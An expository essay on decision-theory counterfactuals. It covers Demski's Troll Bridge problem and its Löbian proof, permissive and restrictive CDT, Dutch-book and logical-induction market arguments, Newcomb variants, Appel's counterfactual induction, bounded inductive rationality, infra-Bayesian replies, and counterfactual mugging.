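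In this problem, Eisenstat's original agent crosses if PA proves that crossing brings +10, and otherwise stays. This rule already includes the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent stays, PA would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. The agent would then cross.

Write □S for "PA proves S". Löb's theorem, which also lay behind the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, can then be written:

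□(□S → S) → □S

PA proves □S → S ("if PA proves S, then S") only for sentences S that it can already prove. If S is a contradiction, □S → S amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves this differently, by showing that a theory able to prove its own consistency could also prove a sentence that, by Gödel's first theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove.

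Let C be "the agent crosses" and let L be the sentence C → U = −10. PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its rule, PA must have proved C → U = +10.
3. The payoff cannot be both −10 and +10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can check any proof that the agent finds, and it knows the agent's rule. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
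5. The agent has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and U = −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if PA proves L, then crossing does bring −10. In symbols, □L → L.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing brings +10, so the agent stays and gets 0. (Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which a commenter showed is not valid in general. Supposing the proof first and the crossing second avoids the difficulty.)

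Another commenter put the argument informally. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore also proved that PA is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

A third commenter thought the proof was worthless because steps 3 to 5 involve an inconsistent PA. The commenter argued that the same method could show that crossing implies 1 = 2. One would suppose that the agent proves this statement, infer that PA is inconsistent and that 1 = 2 is therefore "true" in it, and then apply Löb's theorem. Demski answered that logic allows any supposition, even an absurd one, as long as the conclusion stays conditional on it. For example, one can show that A implies not-not-A by supposing A, then supposing not-A, and deriving a contradiction.

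The parallel argument fails for a different reason. It shows only that crossing implies that PA *proves* 1 = 2, but applying Löb's theorem requires showing that crossing implies 1 = 2 itself. Troll Bridge avoids this problem because the troll responds to a contradiction in PA with an actual payoff of −10, which is the payoff derived in the assumed proof.

### From proofs to probabilities

Demski does not blame this agent for staying, since an agent that acts only on proof cannot cross a bridge whose safety depends on its own consistency. But he thinks it is crazy for the agent to be certain that the bridge would blow up, as though walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent. An agent that weighs risks should do better. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is inconsistent, crossing seems worth 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 10 = 9.8.

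In the second version of the problem, the agent's probabilities "respect logic". Demski uses this phrase to mean either that the agent gives probability one to whatever it can prove or that it gives probability zero to whatever it can refute. These two properties are basically equivalent if the logic is consistent. In an inconsistent logic, the agent can prove and refute every sentence, so the first property would make every probability one and the second would make every probability zero.

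The agent in this version has the second property and follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and it stays if the expectations are equal. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose again that the agent's logic proves L and that the agent crosses. Since its probabilities respect logic, its conditional expectation for crossing is −10 if it is defined. Staying is worth 0, so only the chicken rule can have made the agent cross, and the troll destroys the bridge. Therefore □L → L, and Löb's theorem gives L. The agent values crossing at −10 whatever probability it initially assigned to its own inconsistency. It would still give up the chance of +10 if an explosion reduced utility by only a millionth of a unit.

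Experience does not reliably help. Forced exploration, like the chicken rule, makes an agent act for reasons other than the action looking good, so the troll for an exploring agent also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then stop when it finds the Löbian proof.

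Limiting the agent's reasoning may not avoid the problem either. One commenter objected that if □ means "provable in PA", a limited agent might cross because it has not found the proof yet, and if □ means "provable by this agent's own search", Löb's theorem does not obviously apply to such a weak system. Demski replied that a version of the theorem exists for provers with bounded resources, though it needs extra assumptions because a limited search might miss the right proof.

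A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suspected that Troll Bridge was an artefact of formal logic, where a single contradiction lets you prove anything, and that it would never arise for real agents, whose beliefs are slightly inconsistent. Demski thought it applied to any agent that uses logic, because it arises even for a probabilistic agent that accepts the proofs it finds. He wants to know whether a theory of counterfactuals gives the right answer in a case simple enough to check. He does not claim that such trolls are common, or that an agent is defective if it fails to respect logic.

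### Why the refusal is worse than caution

Trolls that defeat a given agent are easy to invent, and most reveal little about how the agent reasons. For example, an agent might learn by trial and error, with some random exploration and no logic. A troll can blow up the bridge whenever this agent crosses to explore. If the agent initially expects crossing to go badly, it will never learn that crossing can be safe.

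Demski uses two tests to separate this case from Troll Bridge. One is whether the agent fails regardless of its initial beliefs, as it does in Troll Bridge. The trial-and-error agent crosses safely if it starts out optimistic, because it then crosses on purpose every time and the good results confirm its optimism. Demski would also consider a logical agent reasonable if it refused to cross only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent.

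The trial-and-error case would be just as hopeless if the troll punished every crossing not justified by a record of safe crossings. No agent could then build up such a record, so none could ever cross safely. This version fails Demski's other test, whether the agent still seems to have a way out. It is sensible to stay away from a bridge that always blows up. In Troll Bridge, the agent could apparently just walk across, but its own acceptance of the proof stops it.

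The second test relies on an intuition that some people do not share. Defenders of the proof-based agent have told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action can control whether PA is consistent. He agreed that his case against that agent depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable. Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use that inference to decide whether to cross.

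Demski compared the agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who finds a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, concludes that she would bungle the next moves if she made the sacrifice, and rejects it. When questioned, Demski conceded that a player might reasonably take a bad-looking move as a sign that she is playing badly that day. He still objected to the case where the move looks bad only because she expects to blunder afterward, and she expects to blunder only because the move looks bad.

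He admitted that the proof-based agent's reasoning might not be circular in this way. Since that agent can never prove the bridge safe, it has an independent reason to think it would cross only if something were wrong with it. The probabilistic agent lacks this reason, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk. The probabilistic version is therefore a much stronger example against EDT.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because crossing is evidence of an inconsistency that brings out the troll, just as smoking is evidence of a lesion that causes cancer. He had defended EDT at length against similar criticisms, but found that those defences did not work against Troll Bridge.

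Every version of Troll Bridge in Demski's post exploits some form of the chicken rule. But the rule is hard to give up, because it protects agents from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls.

### Loosening the agent's logic

An agent might escape the Troll Bridge argument by trusting proofs a little less. Suppose an explosion has a utility of minus one millionth and the agent assigns probability 0.99 to sentences it has proved. After proving that crossing leads to an explosion, it still assigns a 1% chance to getting +10, so the expected utility of crossing is about 0.1 and it crosses.

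However, a bookmaker can buy tickets on proved sentences from this agent for 99 cents and collect a dollar on each. By the usual standards, the agent should correct its probabilities to avoid this loss, but then it also stops crossing the bridge. Demski knew of no principle under which an agent should be strict about logic everywhere except at the bridge.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that an agent could decide to stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof, or erase the proof afterwards and continue with another line of reasoning. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. Erasing the proof is also a problem, because the agent may be able to work out what it erased by noticing that it is avoiding a line of thought.

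### The step that fails

Demski looks for an agent that fully respects logic in its beliefs and still crosses. The argument connects belief to action only by assuming that an agent that has proved crossing to be bad will not cross for any ordinary reason. This holds for any agent that evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as the inferential theory recommends.

Under permissive CDT, a proof of an ordinary conditional does not force the agent's counterfactual values to change. Suppose an agent's counterfactual values are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and suppose, as in steps 1 and 2, that PA proves L and the agent crosses. The agent may have crossed because crossing had the higher counterfactual value, so its crossing does not imply that PA is inconsistent. The argument therefore never reaches step 5, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

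In a simple case, we can check that no other proof of L takes its place. If these two values are fixed parts of the agent's program, PA can prove that the agent crosses. Then "crossing brings −10" is true exactly when PA is inconsistent. If PA proves only truths, it is consistent, so it does not prove that crossing brings −10.

Since the agent has no proof that crossing is bad, its conditional expectation for crossing can be +10 as well (or slightly less, if it allows for a small chance that PA is inconsistent, with the counterfactual value lowered to match). The two expectations differ only under the supposition that starts the proof:

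| Situation | Conditional value of crossing | Counterfactual value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent actually believes | +10 | +10 |
| What it would believe if PA proved that crossing brings −10 | −10 | +10 |

If a bookmaker met an agent in the state described in the second row, he would profit from a contract worth up to 20 times the agent's probability of crossing. But he has to trade on the beliefs the agent actually holds, which are in the first row. Demski says the two kinds of reasoning should match in the real world but need not match "hypothetically".

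So the Dutch book requires the two values to be equal, but it does not require the agent to derive one from the other. If the agent's logic contained the rule that a proof of "crossing brings −10" makes the counterfactual value −10, that rule would supply the missing step, and the agent would again refuse to cross.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* found it worrying that an agent might keep a counterfactual belief it could prove wrong. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice" he was making to solve the problem. He said counterfactuals must agree with what happens when the agent acts but may differ from what it can deduce. An agent of the kind he describes would never see such a proof about the bridge anyway.

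The worry is more serious for ordinary bridges. An agent might prove that a bridge cannot carry its weight, and its counterfactuals ought to reflect that. Permissive CDT allows the agent to ignore the proof and expect a safe crossing. An agent with that expectation can be Dutch-booked if it gives crossing some positive probability, but this does not explain how the agent would correct the expectation without a rule that the troll could exploit. Demski offers the agent whose two values are both +10 only as a proof of concept, in which the values "just so happen" to agree. He had not constructed a theory whose constraints would make them agree in general.

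### Trolls aimed at the new agent

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its counterfactual and conditional values differ. The proof then works again. Suppose the agent has proved L and crosses anyway. Its conditional value for crossing is −10 and its counterfactual value must be higher, so the troll acts and the payoff is −10. That gives □L → L, and L follows by Löb's theorem.

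Demski accepts this but denies that it is the same kind of problem. The troll now punishes everyone who chooses differently from EDT, and an EDT agent does not cross, so nobody can collect the +10. Staying is therefore correct, and the case fails his second test. His reply is fair, because an agent that has proved L and crosses anyway will be blown up.

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* raised a harder objection. Suppose the agent works out its counterfactual values in some system of reasoning X, separate from PA, and the troll destroys the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X allows the usual logical inferences and can describe the agent's own decisions, every step of the original proof can be repeated inside X. Separating counterfactual reasoning from ordinary reasoning therefore doesn't block the proof unless X also lacks some inference that PA allows.

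Demski agreed that his answer works only if the rules for counterfactuals are extremely weak. That suits the subjective theory, which imposes few rules. But he called it a serious concern that a system with no built-in logic might come to trust something like PA and become vulnerable again. He thought this could happen to his own proposed agent if it started with the wrong beliefs.

The same commenter imagined a second agent, whose counterfactual value for crossing is −10 and which never crosses. Under Demski's answer, crossing the bridge is permissible, but refusing to cross is not irrational. He said that if he thought the Löbian argument was actively irrational, he ought to be able to rule it out, but he had no proposal for doing so.

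## What further constraints would make counterfactuals learnable

Demski's example of an agent that crosses the troll's bridge assumes that the agent's counterfactual and conditional values are both +10. A full theory would have to explain how an agent comes to hold matching values, and the natural answer is that it learns them from experience. Demski tries this out on repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He finds that an agent may never learn them if its only constraint is the one permissive CDT imposes, that a counterfactual must match the facts when its condition is true.

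### Newcomb's problem in a betting market

Suppose an agent plays the version with $1 and $10 many times against a perfect predictor, and its beliefs are the prices in a logical-induction market. Traders can buy and sell shares in counterfactuals. A share on one-boxing or two-boxing is worth whatever the agent would get this round if it took that action. Some traders hold the physical hypothesis, under which one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes. Another trader holds the logical hypothesis, under which one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1. The physical traders start with most of the money, so they set the prices.

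When the market is nearly certain what the agent will do, both hypotheses give almost the same value for that action, so the result doesn't help decide between them. They give different values when the market is unsure. At p = 0.5, the physical values are 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, while the logical values are still 10 and 1. (Two-boxing looks better by 1 on the physical values, so the agent is undecided only if something else, such as a benefit it expects in later rounds, makes up the difference.) The agent gets 10 if it one-boxes and 1 if it two-boxes, so whichever it does, the logical hypothesis is right about that action and the physical hypothesis is wrong by 5. The logical trader should therefore get steadily richer until it sets the prices.

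But suppose the logical trader buys one share on one-boxing at 5 and sells one share on two-boxing at 6. The agent one-boxes and receives 10, so the first share settles at 10 and the trader gains 5. The share on two-boxing is still traded. The physical traders now know that the large box was full, so they conclude that two-boxing would have brought 11. Because they still dominate the market, the price rises from 6 to 11, and the logical trader loses the 5 it gained. Nobody will ever see what two-boxing would have brought in that round, so the price can stay at 11 forever.

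| What the agent does | Share on one-boxing, bought at 5 | Share on two-boxing, sold at 6 | Total | Total with called-off bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | Settles at 10: +5 | Moves to 11: −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Two-boxes | Moves to 0: −5 | Settles at 1: +5 | 0 | +5 |

Demski thought that money bet on the untested side was probably lost for good, and he asked whether the logical trader must lose overall or could break even. With equal numbers of shares, the trader breaks even at any p. Its gain and loss are both 10(1 − p) if the agent one-boxes, and both 10p if the agent two-boxes. With unequal numbers, it wins on one action and loses on the other, but its expected profit at the market's probabilities is still zero. The trader could profit by predicting the agent's choice better than the market does, but that profit would not depend on being right about Newcomb's problem.

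He also asked whether the physical hypothesis can dominate the market's prices forever. The standard set by Garrabrant and colleagues seems to put some limit on this, because it counts every value an unsettled share could still have. After the agent one-boxes, it is still possible that two-boxing would have brought 1. So the balanced trade in the table can never lose, and it might turn out to be worth 10 a round. A market that offered it indefinitely at these prices would violate the standard. To avoid this, the market only has to keep a little weight on the logical hypothesis, and it can go on pricing mostly by the physical one.

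Called-off bets would change the outcome. If the agent one-boxes, the seller refunds any bet on two-boxing, so the logical trader keeps its 5, and it also gains 5 if the agent two-boxes. The physical traders lose money in every uncertain round, and the prices move towards 10 and 1. Demski wants agents to learn this way, but permissive CDT doesn't guarantee that they will.

Eisenstat once defended the agent that sticks with the physical values. Two-boxing always looks better by 1 to this agent, so it one-boxes only as an experiment. It might therefore believe that the predictor fills the large box to reward experimenting and would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for that round's payoff. Nothing the agent observes can refute this. The job applicant in the background section faced a real case of this kind, because the interviewer tolerated a theft only when it was a rare experiment.

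Demski accepted that learning is impossible if the predictor behaves this way, but not that an agent should therefore use a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis everywhere. An agent in the five-and-ten problem should be able to learn what the $10 bill is worth by taking it, and it couldn't if it believed that experiments are special. He conceded that a permissive agent might have an advantage if a predictor really does treat experiments differently. Neither kind of agent can learn this, but a permissive agent that happened to start with the right belief would do well.

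### Exploring when it is worth the risk

An agent can only learn about an action by taking it, so any theory of learning needs to explain when the agent should experiment. Demski rejects forced exploration as too dangerous and prefers exploration for the value of information, in which the agent tries an action that looks worse now because what it learns may help it choose better later.

Suppose one machine always pays 5 and the agent has 100 rounds left. The agent believes a second machine has a 10% chance of always paying 10 and a 90% chance of never paying. Trying the second machine once costs 4 on average in that round, since its expected payoff is 1. If the machine turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 5 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, so the expected gain is 0.1 · 99 · 5 = 49.5 and the experiment is worthwhile. But if the agent also sees a 1% chance that trying the second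 machine would lose it 10,000, the added expected loss of 100 outweighs that gain, and it should not try the machine.

In learning theory, a trap is a mistake that an agent can't recover from. An agent that explores only when it seems worthwhile may never try a safe action that it wrongly believes to be a trap, so we can't prove that it will learn about everything. Demski suggests two results that someone might prove instead. The weaker one would assume that the world contains no traps and that the agent is nearly certain of this from the start. The stronger one would assume nothing about the agent's initial beliefs and show that, if the agent cares enough about the future, only a belief in traps can keep it from exploring enough.

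For permissive CDT, Demski expects that the theorem would also have to exclude Newcomb-like problems. Value-of-information exploration doesn't help there, because the two hypotheses agree about the result of a deliberate experiment. If the market is sure that the agent will one-box, both predict 10, and the agent learns nothing about two-boxing when it gets 10. A defender of permissive CDT could say that the agent eliminates every hypothesis it can test and chooses among the rest by how plausible they seem, and that nobody can do better. Demski rejects this because a bookmaker can exploit the disagreement that remains.

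*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* gives his view some formal support. The true model sometimes fails the post's test, which compares predicted payoffs with conditional ones. But in the known toy games where that happens, another equally accurate model passes, and in that model the agent's choice influences its opponent. This second model plays much the same role as the logical hypothesis in Newcomb's problem. However, if the list of models keeps growing, as it would for an agent open to any computable hypothesis, it becomes hard to guarantee that the true model passes a second test, which checks its accuracy.

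A human supervisor might also give an agent feedback on actions it didn't take. Demski thinks the supervisor could focus on counterfactual expectations that look badly wrong, rather than check every one, and could warn the agent about traps. This would somewhat constrain prices that otherwise never settle. In Newcomb's problem, though, a supervisor who corrected the figure of 11 would already have to believe the logical hypothesis, so the agent would be trusting the supervisor's answer.

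### Two routes to restrictive CDT

Restrictive CDT, the theory Demski favours, needs enough constraints for the agent to learn its counterfactuals. The agent's counterfactual expectations should approach its conditional expectations over time, at least where it gets good feedback. The theory cannot require the two to be equal at every moment, because the Troll Bridge argument would then apply again.

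One option is to add axioms for counterfactuals to permissive CDT, which has only one. The new axioms would have to let the logical trader win in Newcomb's problem while still allowing the agent to cross the troll's bridge. Demski doesn't propose any that do both. The axiom he considered earlier, that exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not-A|B) is true, doesn't help, because the physical hypothesis satisfies it as easily as the logical one. Requiring counterfactual and conditional expectations to be equal would settle Newcomb's problem, but every proof about crossing would then apply directly to its counterfactual value.

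The other route starts from called-off bets, which already give the right result in the market. The problem is how a logical-induction market constructs them. A trader who wants to bet on A given B buys shares in "A and B" and hedges to break even if B is false. A proof that B implies A makes shares in "B and not-A" worthless, so the conditional probability of not-A given B drops to zero even if no one has ever observed B. Since the troll's victim has a proof that crossing brings −10, its conditional expectation for crossing is −10.

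Demski therefore wants a *basic* conditional bet, a called-off bet that traders buy as a single contract and whose price doesn't automatically respond to a proof that B implies A. The agent would evaluate actions by the prices of these contracts. In Troll Bridge, it might then cross because the contract for crossing had the higher price. That is a good reason to cross, so it would block the troll's proof. Demski thought someone might already have devised a similar contract for logical induction, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it, and he suspected that it responded to proofs anyway.

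This gives up the ratio formula, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as a law of conditional probability. Philosophers have questioned the formula before. David Lewis, for example, gave axioms for conditional probability that don't define it as a ratio, which allows conditions with probability zero. But as far as Demski knew, they all kept the formula when P(B) is above zero. He would drop it in that case too, which he calls a more radical departure.

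An agent that avoids Demski's Dutch book by breaking the formula seems to be vulnerable to an older one, because the traditional Dutch book for called-off bets works against any agent that does so. Suppose an agent has proved that crossing brings −10 and gives itself an even chance of crossing, but still values at 90 cents a basic bet that pays $1 if it crosses and gets +10. A bookmaker can use the same kind of trades as before to take about 45 cents from it whatever happens.

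Demski can answer, as he did in Troll Bridge, that the agent never has this proof. But an agent can have a sound proof that an ordinary bridge will collapse, and its conditional bets should reflect that proof. Demski expects the agent to learn this from experience. In many cases where B provably implies A, betting on A given B will turn out to be an excellent bet, and traders who notice the pattern will profit. If crossing the troll's bridge never turns out badly, the agent should be able to treat that bridge as an exception.

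The exception depends on the agent crossing at least occasionally. Suppose it has learned from a thousand ordinary bridges to trust proofs and then considers the troll's bridge for the first time. If it extends that trust to the new case, the argument in Troll Bridge may work again. The agent then stays, all bets on crossing are called off, and it gets no evidence about crossing. Demski thinks this approach will probably need the chicken rule, since an agent that is sure not to take an action learns nothing about it from bets that are always refunded.

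The market's rules would also have to change. If traders can make the trades in that older Dutch book whenever the prices are out of line, their profits will pull the price of the basic conditional bet back towards the ratio formula. *Market Logic I* traces this pressure to classical logic, since a logical-induction market approximates classical probability only because it assumes classical logic. The published version of logical induction builds in this assumption by allowing bets on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not". A market with fewer kinds of bet would leave more room for the prices of basic conditional bets to depart from the ratio formula, but there would be fewer reasons to trust its prices.

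### Pricing impossible suppositions by proof length

Attempts to build counterfactuals into a market began before Demski's post. *Training Garrabrant Inductors to Predict Counterfactuals* gave the agent a separate set of beliefs for each action and had traders take a possible action as an input. Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* (2019) went further by attempting to price claims about logically impossible situations, using the old conjecture that a statement is a counterfactual consequence of A if it has a short proof from A.

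Appel avoided ordinary conditional probabilities for two reasons. A logical inductor learns to give very low probabilities to false sentences before it has disproved them, and traders can then distort probabilities conditional on those sentences while spending very little. He also thought people don't reason by dividing one probability by another. Someone who wonders how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and works out the price. This is close to Demski's idea of treating a conditional bet as basic.

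In Appel's scheme, a false supposition A eventually leads to a contradiction, but the proof may be long. The more a claim shortens that proof when added to A, the lower the upper limit on the claim's value under A. If the shortest proof takes a million steps, and adding the claim cuts it to a thousand, the claim's value is at most about 0.001. If adding the claim doesn't shorten the proof, the limit is 1.

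A claim and its negation can both pass this test, so Appel also required their values to add up to 1. He further required that claims equivalent by simple logic have equal values, that A itself have value 1, and that the value of "X or Y" be at most the value of X plus the value of Y. Values that meet these requirements need not be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events happens, each event, each pair and each group of three could have value ½. The four groups of three would then be worth 2 in total, but their probabilities must add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups. A market that quoted probabilities would charge 3 for shares worth 2, and a trader could gain 1 by betting against all four groups. The market therefore has to quote these looser values, which Appel called valuations.

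In the next post, *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*, he argued that whatever strategy the traders jointly follow, there are prices at which they gain nothing under any valuation that meets the conditions. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and relies on a lemma that he left for a later post. He had also not managed to show that all his conditions can hold together, because of difficulty with the last one, about "X or Y".

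Even if the proof is complete, it shows only that the market can avoid being exploited. Appel deferred the question of what such a market learns and didn't use the market to make decisions. The market also seems a poor fit for restrictive CDT, because its prices follow short proofs by design, and Troll Bridge began as Eisenstat's counterexample to a conjecture that relied on proof length.

### Learning without counterfactual payoffs

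In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces a series of decisions, chooses an option each time and receives a reward. The theory avoids the problem of untested counterfactuals by not defining what reward any other option would have given.

In place of counterfactuals, the agent considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate in every round. Two conditions make it rational:

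- On average and in the long run, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises 10. (The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, which dividing every amount by 11 would ensure.) The predictor is perfect, so every test pays exactly the promised 10. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and after that its own estimate must be at least 10. By the first condition, the agent's rewards must then average at least 10. Two-boxing pays only 1, so the agent has to one-box in a share of rounds that approaches 100%.

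A physical hypothesis might recommend two-boxing and promise 1 + 10p. At p = 0.5, it promises 6 but each test yields 1, a shortfall of 5. As the agent approaches almost always one-boxing, the promise approaches 11 and the shortfall approaches 10. The hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, and the agent keeps rejecting it because of its record. Using this record works where permissive CDT failed, because the record changes only when the agent follows the recommendation, much as a called-off bet pays only when its condition is true.

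Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both conditions and show how to build one. In each round, the hypotheses bid in an auction, and none can bid more than it owns. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its money and has to wait for a small allowance to build up before it can bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. It one-boxes because of a general theorem that if a fast program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run.

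Another of their examples resembles the unfair game of matching pennies. One option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. Judged by physical counterfactuals, an agent that takes the ½ could always have had 1 instead, and no deterministic agent can avoid regret. Under the new theory, the 1 doesn't count because no agent ever receives it, and the agent learns to take the ½ in nearly every round.

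In such problems, the agents mostly choose as EDT recommends, although they have no conditional probabilities. They can learn to cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but aren't guaranteed to. The theory also leaves out much of what Demski wanted from counterfactuals. The agents care only about the current round, so a hypothesis isn't properly penalized for recommending a choice that spoils every later round. They must also keep testing any hypothesis that promises a high enough reward, including one that recommends pressing a button that destroys the world. Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question whether stronger conditions could give their agents the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor. For now, the theory supports one-boxing without relying on the Dutch book.

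### The infra-Bayesian reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Appel, took a different approach in a comment on Demski's post. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each complete description of its environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, and it chooses the policy with the best guarantee whatever the rest is like. So it can learn something useful even if none of its hypotheses is entirely true.

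Demski wrote that the conditions under which such an agent learns were still wide open. Kosoy replied that the absence of traps is clearly enough in some cases. If time divides into separate episodes and the agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, it can treat each hypothesis as a slot machine and use a standard algorithm to find the best one. She added that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be read as joint beliefs about observations and actions, in the style of EDT.

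According to Demski, an infra-Bayesian agent settles on the single most useful partial hypothesis, whereas a logical inductor learns every useful pattern that its traders can detect. He gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict the agent's strategy but not its dice rolls. One trader could bet that no strategy will do better in the long run than playing each move a third of the time. If the trader loses, the agent is already doing better than that. If it wins, the agent comes to expect no more from any other strategy and should settle on the even mix. Demski thought this kind of argument could become a proof, but he didn't supply one.

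Kosoy also asked for a case in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't respect logic. Demski had no example and said he wasn't claiming that it would fail. He found it plausible that such an agent would handle Troll Bridge well by discarding any hypothesis that led it to stay on the wrong side. He objected that this wouldn't explain which reasoning is correct. Such an explanation matters if the goal is to understand counterfactuals, but less if the goal is to build an agent that performs well.

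Her sharpest objection to the method was to ask why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent if the environment offers no such trades. She argued that standards for beliefs should come from what helps an agent reach its goals. Demski agreed that this was a weakness. He defended Dutch-book reasoning by its record of producing principles that are attractive on other grounds, and said he would welcome a formal link to more practical standards. The two-condition theory of 2023 is arguably a step in that direction, since it uses the rewards an agent actually gets as its standard.

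### The programme since 2021

Demski opened his 2021 post by saying he had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics. He hoped the post would contain nearly everything a decision theorist needs to know about counterfactuals, and he listed questions for others to work on. But he wrote that he had not yet constructed a way out of Troll Bridge. No finished version of the missing axioms or the basic conditional bet has since appeared in the work discussed here.

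The 2023 paper, the largest formal advance that bears his name, does not use counterfactual payoffs. It also notes that decision theorists had no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in Newcomb-like problems. This gap also affects restrictive CDT, because its counterfactuals are supposed to approach EDT's conditional expectations.

Other writers continued to cite the 2021 post occasionally during 2022 when discussing functional decision theory and Troll Bridge. It came up again on 27 January 2026, in a comment on *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its language model Claude to have. Mowshowitz argued that the document should discuss functional decision theory, which he considers correct despite its open problems. The commenter doubted that the matter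 was settled and posted a table of researchers' views that Claude had compiled. The table listed Demski among those who regard decision theory as unsolved and quoted his 2021 admission that he had no concrete way out.

A table assembled by a language model from older quotations is weak evidence of what those researchers believed in 2026. Still, nobody in that exchange pointed to a completed version of Demski's theory. The commenter mentioned a newer framework called MUPI, in which an agent is uncertain which program it is running and updates its beliefs about the whole universe when it considers an action. Like the inferential theory, MUPI avoids logical counterfactuals by treating a possible action as information. If such an agent also respected logic in Demski's sense, it would face the Troll Bridge problem.

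## Problems where the payoff depends on the agent's policy

Even a finished version of restrictive CDT would leave some decision problems unsolved. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that none of his proposals deals with counterfactual mugging or several related puzzles. The payoffs in these problems depend on the agent's policy, including what it would do after observations it never makes. Requiring cdt(a) = edt(a) constrains how an agent values its actions after an observation, but it may not lead the agent to the best policy.

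### Seeing the prediction before choosing

Demski described one such puzzle, transparent Newcomb, in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). A small box holds $100, a large one can hold $1,000, and both are glass. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the large box for the real agent. Otherwise, it leaves that box empty. An agent that would take only the large box on seeing it full therefore gets $1,000, and one that would take both gets $100.

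Suppose the agent sees a full large box and takes what it sees at face value. The perfect predictor fills the box only for agents that go on to one-box, so the agent must assign probability zero to two-boxing. Since the Dutch book doesn't constrain beliefs about actions with probability zero, the agent may believe that two-boxing would bring $1,100, or that it would be a disaster. If it expects $1,100, it takes both boxes despite having been certain that it wouldn't. Because the predictor is perfect, this can happen only inside its simulation.

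Experience doesn't correct either belief. Demski considered an agent based on logical induction that plays many rounds and explores pseudorandomly. If a rich trader in its market bets that two-boxing in front of a full box would be catastrophic, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000 a round. If the trader bets that two-boxing would be wonderful, the agent two-boxes in the simulation, so it finds the large box empty except in rounds where it will explore by one-boxing. The real agent never two-boxes in front of a full box, so neither trader loses money. In both cases, the agent becomes nearly certain that it one-boxes whenever it sees a full box.

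Things get worse if the agent explores by refusing any action it is too sure it will take. Seeing the full box makes the agent certain that it will one-box, so this rule forces it to two-box. Demski had expected an agent that updates on seeing the full box to two-box, but found this "a really weird reason" for doing so.

He also noticed that the agent has relevant data it isn't using. It can calculate what its own program would do on seeing the large box full, even in rounds where the box is empty. It would then find that the box is empty whenever the program would have two-boxed. This made him more hopeful that agents could learn about actions they don't take, though he hadn't found an algorithm that used the data to choose an action.

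### Equal expectations and bad policies

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 · $1,000 − 0.5 · $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, its conditional expectation is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Physical counterfactuals give the same values, so there is no difference between the two for a bookmaker to exploit. The agent therefore satisfies Demski's constraint, but it refuses to pay, and that policy is worth $450 less than paying. Before the toss, the agent would have wanted to commit to paying.

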